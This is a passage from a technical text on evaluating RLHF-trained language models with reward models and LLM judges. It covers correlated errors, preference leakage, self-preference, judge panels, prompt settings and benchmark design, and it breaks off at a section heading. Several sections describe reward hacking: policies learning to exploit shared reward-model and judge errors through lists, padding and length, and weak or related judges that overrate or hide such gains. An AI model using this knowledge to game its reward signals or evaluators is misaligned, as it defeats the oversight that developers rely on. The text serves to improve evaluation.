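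Meta used human raters to compare Llama 2 with other companies' models on about 4,000 prompts, with three raters for each comparison. The largest Llama 2 chat model won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, a win rate of about 52% if ties count as half a win. The raters' agreement, on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lowest for closely matched models. The prompts included no coding or reasoning. Results like this show how the finished model compares with its competitors, but they don't isolate what RLHF contributed, since the opponent wasn't the model before RLHF.

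### Testing the reward model instead of the policy

Testing a reward model once, on a fixed set of pairs where the human choice is known, takes less work than judging each policy it trains, but it misses changes in the reward model's accuracy as the policy's answers change. Several benchmarks test reward models this way. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labelers on about 70% of pairs from the supervised model of the same size, but on only 62% of pairs from the RLHF policy. The labelers' agreement with one another also fell, from 71% to a rather uncertain 60%, so the RLHF policy's pairs were probably harder to judge. Bai and colleagues saw a similar drop, from 74% accuracy on answers from early models to 67% on answers from recent policies.

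*RewardBench 2* (2025) tested whether its accuracy scores predict the results of PPO. They did so roughly among poor reward models, but better ones, with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5, led to about equally good policies. Results fell sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. When the base models differed, even the top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that proxies of similar accuracy behaved differently under optimization.

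*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. Accuracy depends only on which of two answers the reward model scores higher, but PPO and related methods also depend on how far apart the scores are. If a reward model gives almost the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write, the policy has little to learn from, even when every pair is in the right order. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given gain in true quality grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this lower bound tenfold.

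A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than a much less accurate one. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, but experiments on language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some of them, training on a proxy with more widely spread scores gave better results than training on the true reward. Accuracy still matters because an inaccurate reward model is easier to exploit. But the spread depends on the policy as well as the reward model. The same reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's likely answers and nearly identical scores to another's, and a benchmark that doesn't take the policy into account can't distinguish these cases.

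## Choosing a judge that does not share the reward model's errors

A judge can be connected to a reward model in several ways. Both may have learned from the same labelers' choices or started from the same pretrained model. The judge may have written or labeled some of the training data, or it may belong to the same model family as the policy. Language models with none of these connections still make many of the same mistakes, so independence is a matter of degree, which a developer can measure with some human-labeled comparisons.

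### A test for overlapping errors

Take a few hundred pairs of answers for which people have picked the better one. Record which answer the reward model scores higher and which one the judge prefers, and count every departure from the human choice as an error. Suppose the reward model errs on 30% of pairs and the judge on 20%. If their errors were independent, both would err on 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of pairs. Suppose both actually err on 14%. The correlation between their errors, known as the phi coefficient, is then

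$$\phi = \frac{0.14 - 0.06}{\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}} \approx 0.44$$

This judge is a poor check on the reward model. It agrees with people on 80% of all pairs, but it errs on 47% of the pairs that the reward model gets wrong (14 out of every 30) and only 9% of the pairs that the reward model gets right. A less accurate judge can be more useful if it shares fewer of the reward model's errors. If a judge errs on 25% of all pairs, and both it and the reward model err on 9% of all pairs, the correlation between their errors is only 0.08. That judge catches 70% of the reward model's mistakes, compared with 53% for the first judge.

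In this example the standard error of phi is about one over the square root of the number of pairs, or 0.05 with 400 pairs. Noisy labels are a bigger problem, because a wrong label makes two correct verdicts look like a shared error. InstructGPT's labelers agreed about 73% of the time, the rate expected if each erred at random on about 16% of pairs. With one such label per pair, a reward model and a judge with unrelated errors would appear to err together on about 13% of pairs, nearly the 14% in the example. Using the majority of five labels would lower that figure to about 7%, so the test needs several labels per pair.

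Some pairs are also hard for everyone, which makes errors overlap even between otherwise unrelated models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether this explained the overlap among LLM judges by shuffling each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. The average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty, at least as measured by human disagreement, explained little of the overlap.

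For an RLHF run, each pair should contain one answer from the trained policy and one from the starting model S, because training changes which errors are common. The direction of the judge's errors also matters, because they inflate the measured gain only when they favor the policy. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures this direction with error bias, which is the share of the policy's human-judged losses that the judge counts as wins, minus the share of its human-judged wins that the judge counts as losses. A judge that errs at the same rate in both directions scores zero.

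### Shared preference data and a shared base model

A developer can rule out some judges before the test by looking at how they were built. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of a shared pretrained model. They pretrained Google's T5 model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data, producing 25 reward models per size and task.

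All 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs. They differed when one reward model picked the best of several answers and the others scored its pick. Those built on the same pretrained model as the one that chose gave the pick higher scores than those from another pretraining run, and this gap remained at the largest size. Reinforcement learning made the reward models disagree more, especially those from different pretraining runs.

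Even a change as small as a different seed, with the same architecture and text corpus, removes some of the shared error. This suggests that two reward models built on the same base are weak checks on each other. Eisenstein and colleagues apply this to the split-data test by Bai and colleagues, in which both reward models started from base models trained on the same text. They argue that the gap between the two reward models may understate the reward hacking.

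They also tried using the disagreement to improve training by averaging or otherwise combining the scores of five reward models. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with a single large reward model beat the supervised model 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared a pretrained model raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members came from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%.

Even the more diverse ensemble unanimously rewarded several tricks. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length. News summaries from the policy trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, all five reward models had made the same extrapolation error, so comparing their scores would not have revealed it.

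Eisenstein and colleagues mainly used a larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preference data, as the evaluator in these experiments. They suspected that its errors were correlated with those of the smaller reward models, so they also prompted PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen the preference data. Judging with PaLM 2 revealed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point. They conclude that an evaluator trained on the same preference data can overestimate performance. PaLM 2 also had a different base model and judged responses in a different way, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from the data. Whatever the cause, a general model from elsewhere is a better choice of judge than a larger reward model trained on the developer's own labels.

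Using a different base model for the judge does not remove errors in the labels. New human judges, like those Ouyang and colleagues hired, avoid the original labelers' quirks but still have the tastes that most people share.

### A judge that supplied training data

Li and colleagues use the term "preference leakage" for the inflation that arises when the judge is related to the model that produced the training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the fine-tuned models against one another on two sets of prompts.

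The preference leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge exceeds its average win rate across both teachers. If the student's own teacher gives it a win rate of 60% and the other teacher gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. The published figure is the average of the two students' scores. The table shows results for students built on Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o and Gemini as the original teachers.

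| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges in the last row, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0, are weaker than the others, so noisier verdicts may explain part of the low score. Leakage also isn't universal, since the scores for the two student models were −0.1% and 1.7% when the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

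In RLHF, a related model more often judges answers than writes them. Li and colleagues tested this case by having the teachers label pairs of answers and training the students on those labels with DPO. The leakage score fell to 5.2%. This is only partly reassuring, because a policy trained by reinforcement learning on a judge's verdicts can keep shifting toward whatever the judge overrates, as apparently happened with AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators.

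If S and the policy both learned from the judge's answers, some leakage cancels when the evaluation compares them directly, but not when it compares the policy with another company's model.

Warning the judge about its bias doesn't help much. Li and colleagues found that judges identified answers from their own students (models trained on their outputs) about as often as random guessing would, although a small trained classifier could tell which of three students wrote an answer 82% of the time. On human-labeled pairs, GPT-4's error bias toward its students was 17.8 points without a warning in the prompt and 18.3 with one. Calibrating the verdicts on a separate set reduced it to 7.3. In another test, a third model rewrote the answers to remove their style before judging, which cut the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini teachers from 17.5% to 9.0%, so much of the leakage seems to come from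 style. A simpler way for developers to avoid leakage is to record which models wrote or labeled their data and choose a judge from outside those families.

### Self-preference and deserved preference

A judge can favor the policy's answers even if it had no part in the policy's training. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference as a model favoring its own outputs over texts by other models or people. It distinguishes this from self-recognition, since a model can prefer its own text without identifying it. A measure of self-preference bias has to exclude any preference the judge's answers deserve, which a simple count of how often it picks its own answer does not do. As *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out, a strong model paired with a much weaker one should pick its own answer nearly every time.

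Tasks with known answers can show whether a judge prefers its own answers because they are correct. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used such tasks, including competition mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Strong models favored their own answers mostly because those answers were right. But when strong models were wrong, they favored their own answers more often than weaker models did, which is worrying for evaluation.

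Another way is to hold the answers fixed and change the judge. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers and their own on 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 verdicts in total. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% of the available support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, while the other three gave them 42.1%. Both judges therefore added 7.6 points to their own family's support. The increase averaged 6.7 points across the four families and ranged from 3.4 to 8.4. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others gives a different result, a 16-point gap for Qwen (62% against an average of 46%) and almost none for Yi, because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the group and Yi's were the weakest.

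The family effect remained after controlling for blind human verdicts on a subset of the pairs. Awuni and colleagues also found that judges assigned roughly twice as much probability per token to text from their own family. Adding this probability to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. Judges may prefer text that is predictable to them, although the experiment doesn't establish that predictability causes the preference. The judges were fairly old open models that matched the human consensus on only 57% of pairs, so the effect may differ in size for current models.

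In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on image captions. After adjusting for differences between writers and between judges, they found that all 12 models they tested favored their own captions. Models in some families, such as LLaVA, also favored captions by other models in the same family.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) restricted the comparison to answers of nearly equal quality. Two models outside the test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored answers by 20 models on a ten-point scale, and a pair counted as equal if the scores differed by 0.25 or less. The paper then compared each judge's rate of choosing its own answers against a baseline that excluded them. More capable judges were often no less biased, and sometimes more so. But the definition of equal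 quality depends on two language models, so any preference they share with a judge would distort the result. On deliberately difficult cases, the method matched human groupings about 80% of the time.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found no self-preference under blind conditions. They had ten recent models choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 and then rate one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. But the average effect was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The models wrote no text in this task, so the judges had no writing style to prefer. If predictable wording causes family preference, one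 would expect this result, and it doesn't contradict what Awuni and colleagues found.

Telling the judge that a selection was its own rather than another model's raised the selection's score by about 0.4 points, regardless of its actual source. An evaluation should therefore hide authorship from the judge, including any model names in the answers.

### Similar errors in unrelated models

Choosing a judge from another company removes family preference but leaves much of the shared error. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of several hundred models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, with 71 models and more than 14,000 questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and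 13%.

Models' errors overlapped more when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for these connections. In the set of 71 models, a shared company added about 2 percentage points to the agreement on wrong answers, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added more than 5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A stronger judge may therefore be more accurate than a weak one but share more errors with a reward model built on a strong base.

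Newer studies find the same pattern on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. At that correlation, 30 estimates are about as informative as 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not detectably more similar between models of the same family than between models of different families.

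Grading with a rubric doesn't prevent judges from sharing errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with two "decision models", a different kind of judge, from two separate vendors. The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the decision models. Using each vendor's higher-tier model didn't remove the correlation. The study could not determine how much of the correlation came from shared training, overly literal reading of the rubric, or conventions that the human raters never wrote down.

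This experimental work gives a sense of how much overlap is normal, but none of it measures the overlap between a particular reward model and a particular judge. Kohli found an average error correlation of 0.44 among nine judges on RewardBench, a set of preference pairs, so the judge in the example above is about as correlated with its reward model as one ordinary LLM judge is with another. On a different task, the correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The highest was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies, so choosing models by company alone could have produced the most correlated pair.

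### One strong judge or a panel

If judges made independent errors, a majority vote among them would soon be almost always right. Kohli tested this with nine judges from seven families on three sets of questions about whether one sentence follows from or best explains others, each labeled by 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth depends on the average correlation between their errors:

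$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Five judges are equivalent to 1.96, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the effective number above 2.6. Picking only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation.

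On the main dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On RewardBench, the panel was right 92.7% of the time and its best member 95.5%. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes barely helped. When all nine judges agreed on the main dataset, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The loss from voting was larger in the Colombian law study, where a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%.

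Verga and colleagues reported in 2024 that panels of smaller models outperformed single large judges. Kohli points out that they compared the panel with the average judge, which a panel can easily beat, rather than with the best judge. But finding the best judge requires human labels, and a panel at least protects a developer who has none from relying on a bad judge.

Using a panel of judges reduces family preference more than it improves accuracy. If one of three judges raises support for a model from its own family by 6.7 points and the other two add nothing, the panel's average moves by only 2.2 points. Koyama and colleagues likewise found that combining judges reduced preference for particular models while maintaining agreement with people. The choice of judges still affects the result. In Awuni and colleagues' data, panels with one judge from the same family as one of the two candidates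 gave a different outcome from a balanced panel on 18.5% of comparisons.

When labels are available, it is better to test several candidate judges on them and rely mainly on the one that catches the most reward-model errors and has little bias toward the policy. It also helps to add one or two judges from other families and report their results separately. If the main judge shows a gain of eight points and another shows one point, averaging them to 4.5 hides the disagreement that most needs explaining. Agreement among judges, even on a mixed panel like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used, is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judges' errors are correlated and a policy can learn to mislead judges that were not used in its training.

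### When no stronger judge exists

Developers often choose the most capable model available as the judge, but when the policy is itself among the most capable models, they may not find a stronger one. A weaker judge distorts the comparison predictably. Kim and colleagues had models grade multiple-choice answers by comparing them with their own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared wrong answers as correct. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong when those answers differed from their own.

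Suppose S can answer the easiest 70 of 100 questions, the judge the easiest 80, and the trained policy the easiest 90. Assume also that when two models are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. The judge marks an answer correct when it matches the judge's own. S therefore scores 82, from 70 correct answers and 12 errors it shares with the judge. The policy scores 86, from the 80 questions that both it and the judge answer correctly and 6 shared errors. Training raised accuracy by 20 points, but the judge reports a gain of 4. A weak judge can therefore hide a real improvement as well as report a false one.

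A judge must be able to tell better answers from worse ones on the prompts in question, and this ability need not follow a model's overall ranking. On Kohli's main dataset, the most accurate judge was the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, ahead of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yang and colleagues screened judges by showing them pairs with a large difference in quality and keeping only the judges that chose correctly at least 80% of the time. A judge that fails such a test is of no use, but passing it is little evidence that a judge can decide close comparisons between two frontier models.

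A judge can also use information that the policy lacked when it answered. With a reference solution, it only has to compare two texts instead of solving the problem. It can run code and look up claims. Human specialists can bring knowledge that no available model has, though they are slow and expensive. These advantages help most with judging correctness and less with open-ended writing, where a frontier policy and an equally strong judge may have the same standard for a good answer.

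Human labels are hard to replace when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that, under this condition, no method of correcting the judge's verdicts can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. Some of those labels should go to pairs on which the judge and the reward model agree, because comparing their verdicts won't reveal errors they share.

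## Setting up a comparison with an LLM judge

After choosing a judge, a team still has to make decisions that can change which model wins. When Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare summaries from a DPO policy and a PPO policy, the DPO policy won 47% of comparisons under one set of instructions and 54% under another. The team therefore needs to settle the whole procedure before seeing any results and publish it with the win rate.

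### Prompts, opponents and answers

The first step is to collect prompts that are absent from training and resemble what people will ask the finished model. A policy may do unusually well on prompts for which training already rewarded it. Removing exact duplicates won't catch prompts that share an author or a template with the training data, but splitting the data by customer, as Ouyang and colleagues did, keeps most of these out of the test set.

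Win rates also depend on the kind of prompt, so results on one kind can be a poor guide to results on another. Rafailov and colleagues trained their policies on Reddit posts, where the DPO policy's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and the PPO policy's 57%. On news articles, the figures were 36% and 26%. The human-written summaries may have been better for news than for Reddit, so the drop doesn't show how much worse the policies' summaries became.

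The starting model S is the right comparison model for measuring what training added. A fixed outside model lets readers compare results across papers, but once a policy beats it 95% of the time, the win rate can't rise much further, so later checkpoints are hard to tell apart. A team that wants both can run both comparisons and treat the one with S as the main result.

Both models should then answer under the conditions in which people will use them, with the same system prompt and length limit. Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, can matter more than the training method. Rafailov and colleagues found that people preferred a PPO policy's summaries at temperature 1 over its summaries at temperature 0 only 17% of the time. If the two models work best at different temperatures, the team can find each one's best setting on separate prompts.

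A low length limit may hurt the policy more than S because RLHF often lengthens answers, and the limit cuts long ones short. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, capped answers at 2,048 tokens and warns that truncation may have affected how much his judges agreed. It is worth counting how many of each model's answers reach the limit.

### Pairs, single grades or rubrics

For two models, pairwise comparison is usually the best choice because it picks up small differences. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, as Zheng, Chiang and colleagues point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), so grading answers one at a time takes fewer judgments for a long series of checkpoints. They also turned GPT-4's single grades into pairwise choices. Leaving out ties, these choices matched people's as often as GPT-4's direct comparisons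 did, but there were more ties.

Single grades also depend heavily on the judge. Ayyagari had several judges grade the same ten models' answers out of 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro's grades averaged 9.58 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 7.64. A grade of 8.5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge gave it, and grades from a judge that gives almost everything a 9 or 10 can't show much improvement.

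Rubrics work well for prompts with requirements that a judge can check one by one. If training used a rubric, the evaluation needs different criteria, because the policy has already learned to satisfy the old ones. Evaluators need to write the new criteria before anyone has seen the answers.

### What to tell the judge

Rafailov and colleagues first used a simple prompt that had GPT-4 choose which summary better covered the most important points of a post. They noticed that it chose longer, more repetitive summaries than people did, so they wrote a second prompt that added "without including unimportant or irrelevant details" and the statement that a good summary is precise and concise. The table shows how often each model's summaries beat those of the PPO policy at temperature 0.

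| Judge | DPO policy | Supervised model | PPO policy at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| People | 58% | 43% | 17% |

The concise prompt came closer to the human result in two of the three comparisons, but it was still 11 points too low for the supervised model. The human figures are also uncertain. With 272 responses, the 58% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so 54% is within the margin but 47% is not.

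On the DPO comparison, GPT-4 agreed with people on 70% of individual judgments under the simple prompt and 67% under the concise one. If anything, the simple prompt had the better agreement, even though its win rate was less accurate. A win rate is accurate when the judge's errors in the two directions cancel, and an agreement rate doesn't show whether they do. Anyone choosing between prompts should therefore use human labels to check both the win rate and the agreement rate.

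Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were closer to those from human judges. That was reasonable, but the choice also favored their own method, and choosing the prompt using labels from a separate set of pairs would have been cleaner. *β-DPO* (2024), which presents a variant of their method, lists the simple wording as its summary prompt, so its win rates aren't comparable with theirs.

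For dialogue, "Direct Preference Optimization" asked GPT-4 only which response was more helpful. In one example, a user wanted help with an essay on the civil rights movement. The DPO policy wrote a long passage that called African Americans the dominant ethnic group in the United States at the time and broke off at the length limit. GPT-4 preferred it to a short reply asking what the user wanted to write about, because it was more detailed. Asking only about helpfulness let GPT-4 reward detail without checking its accuracy. A better prompt would tell the judge to penalize factual errors heavily and to credit extra material only if the user needs it.

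*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested judges on tasks where a model calls software tools. The structure of the judge's prompt had a larger effect than any other setting, at 4.8 to 6.5 points, but the effect varied with the judge and with the model that wrote the answers. A prompt that worked with one judge therefore needs to be checked again when the judge changes.

### Reasoning and reference answers

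Language models write one word after another, so reasoning can influence a verdict only if it comes first. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten math questions, each judged twice with the two answers in opposite orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 6 of 20 when it had to solve the problem before grading. It could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was grading misled it. When it first solved the problem in a separate call and then saw its own solution as a reference, it failed in 3 of 20.

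More recent results are mixed. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared several ways of prompting a judge on 400 pairs with human labels. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 7.3 points. Adding a five-part rubric and judging each pair in both orders brought the gain to 11.5 points. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small enough to be due to chance. *AgentJudgeBench* found that asking for reasoning had almost no effect.

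Reference answers can even make a judge less accurate. In *AgentJudgeBench*, showing the correct solution lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 3.9 points and GPT-5.4's by 1.5, perhaps because both models followed the reference too closely. A reference is safest for questions with a single right answer. If several solutions work, the judge's instructions should say so.

A judge's stated reasons help a team find obvious mistakes, but they don't reliably show what influenced the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached made-up labels to pairs of answers and then swapped the labels. On factual questions with one answer dated 1950 and the other 2025, swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o picked the first answer by 30 percentage points. Its reasons never mentioned the dates. The output format put the choice before the reason, so reasons written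 first might be more revealing. Either way, the team should hide authorship, dates and file names from the judge.

### Ties, judge versions and records

The judge needs a way to declare a tie, or it will have to pick a winner between equally good answers. Zheng and colleagues also call a pair a tie if the verdict changes when the answers swap places. Judges sometimes give unreadable verdicts too. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts didn't follow the required format, and he fixed this by making the software accept only "A", "B" or "tie". *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports that a small Llama judge gave readable verdicts only 54% of the time, even with a revised prompt. Counting unreadable verdicts as ties would pull the win rate toward 50%, and dropping them would bias it if one model's answers cause more of them. It is better to ask the judge again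 and report how many verdicts are still unreadable.

The team should also use the same version of the judge throughout. On Arena-Hard, a standard set of test prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 disagreed about which model was better in 5 of 45 pairs. A version can also become unavailable, as an older Gemini model did on Google's cloud platform during Ayyagari's study. If the judge changes partway through a project, the team has to rejudge both models' stored answers with the new version.

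An LLM judge isn't fully repeatable, even with a fixed version at temperature 0. Two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of Arena-Hard comparisons, while two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on only 0.13%. These differences largely averaged out, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, which matters most when the models being compared have close scores.

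For each comparison, the team should store the prompt, both answers, their order, the judge's complete output and the model name the provider returned. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* checked the returned names to confirm that no other model had replied. With these records, someone else can apply a length correction or a different judge without regenerating the answers.

### The standard test sets

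MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, consists of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and coding. The second turn follows up on the first. For instance, the user asks for a travel post, then asks for it to be rewritten with every sentence starting with A. To test GPT-4 as a judge, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers by six models.

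On first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Papers still cite these figures, but the figures exclude every case where either side declared a tie or GPT-4's verdict changed when the order of the answers was swapped. With those cases included, agreement was 66% and 63%. Agreement also rose with the gap between the models, from about 70% for the most evenly matched pairs to close to 100% for the most unequal. It is likely to be nearer 70% when comparing a policy with its starting model, or two neighboring checkpoints.

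AlpacaEval grew out of AlpacaFarm, where the choices of a prompted GPT-4 judge matched the human majority's 65% of the time. In AlpacaEval 2, the judge compares a model's answers to 805 single-turn prompts with those of a GPT-4 model from November 2023. Arena-Hard uses 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model, and its judge writes its own answer to each prompt before comparing the other two.

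These sets remain useful for comparison with older papers, but teams now tend to use their own prompts with recent judges. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all at high reasoning effort, and published the exact model identifiers. Cheaper judges are also common. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) graded 615 questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, then regraded them with small models from Anthropic and OpenAI to check whether the differences between models persisted.

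### Judges on pairs with a known answer

Agreement with people is a weak test of a judge when people can't tell which answer is right. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *JudgeBench* by starting from hard questions with known answers. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Pairing a right answer with a wrong one gave 350 pairs, 154 of them on general knowledge and the rest on reasoning, math and coding. Because the same model wrote both answers, the judge gets little help from differences in style.

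Each judge compares each pair of responses in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. GPT-4o scored 56.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3% and o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, 80.9%. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o as barely better than guessing. That is a little harsh, because a judge that guessed independently on each call would give contradictory verdicts half the time and score only 25%.

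Models judged solutions about as accurately as they solved the problems themselves. Coding was an exception, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the problems but picked the right solution only 64% of the time. Its overall judging accuracy fell to 44.8% on pairs it had written. GPT-4o was also less accurate on Claude's pairs than on its own, but only by about 3 points. This is another reason not to use a judge from the policy's own family.

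JudgeBench is still in use. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* lists JudgeBench accuracies between 54% and 84% for 32 judges, and *VERA* (2026) reports 57% and 62% for two small models trained to judge. Today's strongest models probably do better than any of these.

*RankJudge* (2026) tests judges on whole conversations, and some open-weight models ranked above proprietary ones. On the hardest tasks in *AgentJudgeBench*, every judge was between 77% and 82% accurate without a reference. When judges of very different ability score about the same, a more expensive one may not help.

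### Why ordinary agreement is not enough

Suppose a judge always prefers the response that uses some trick, while people always prefer the other response, and that the trick appears in 2% of ordinary pairs. If the judge agrees with people on 85% of the remaining pairs, its overall agreement is 83%, which looks fine. Now suppose RLHF trains the policy to use the trick on 40% of prompts, and that on the remaining 60% the policy is exactly as good as S. Agreement drops to 51%, and the judge gives the policy a win rate of 70%, whereas people would give it 30%. A policy is likely to learn such a trick if the reward model also favors it.

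Zheng and colleagues found that judges with similar accuracy on ordinary answers can differ widely on padded ones. On Chatbot Arena votes without ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time, Claude-v1 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. The researchers then took 23 answers containing lists and added a reworded copy of the list to each. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time. A policy trained with a reward model that gives long lists higher scores could well learn to write such padded answers.

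*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found the same weakness in language models that checked pairs of English sentences in which one is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. The models agreed with the human majority on about 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose official label native speakers rejected, while a single person found 47%. There were only 19 such pairs, so these percentages are rough. Still, a judge can get a high score by accepting almost every label, because most labels are right.

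The human labels used to check a judge should cover answer pairs from the most heavily optimized checkpoint. A team can also plant faults, such as padding or a wrong figure, in otherwise good answers and count how often the judge prefers the faulty version.

### A plan for 800 prompts

Suppose a team wants to compare a policy P with its starting model S on 800 prompts. It first sets aside another 100 prompts, has people label each pair of answers, and uses these labels to choose the judge's instructions. It then fixes the instructions, the judge version and the rule for ties.

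Each model answers all 800 prompts once. The judge compares each pair of answers in both orders, which takes 1,600 calls. P wins a pair if the judge prefers it both times, or prefers it once and declares a tie once. If the two verdicts contradict each other, the pair is a tie. With 380 wins, 160 ties and 260 losses, P's win rate is 57.5%, counting each tie as half a win. Whether 800 prompts are enough depends on how small a difference the team needs to detect.

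Soumik paid between $0.001 and $0.015 for each pair judged in both orders, using models from 2025. At those rates the whole run would cost between $0.80 and $12. A current flagship model that reasons before answering costs more. If each call takes 1,500 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the run uses 2.4 million input tokens and 1.6 million output tokens. At assumed prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the run would cost $52. Output accounts for $40 of that, so a judge that writes 5,000 tokens per call would raise the total to $212.

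Five runs over the 800 pairs, at 1,000 output tokens per call, would cost $260, about what AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers would have charged to judge the pairs once. Most teams can therefore afford to repeat the judging and still pay for some human labels.

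## Correcting for position, length and formatting

An LLM judge may prefer an answer because it came first, is longer, or has more headings and lists. The evaluator chooses the order of the answers, so position bias is easy to balance out. Length and formatting are harder to correct for because RLHF changes them, often in the direction the judge favors.

### How often the order changes the verdict

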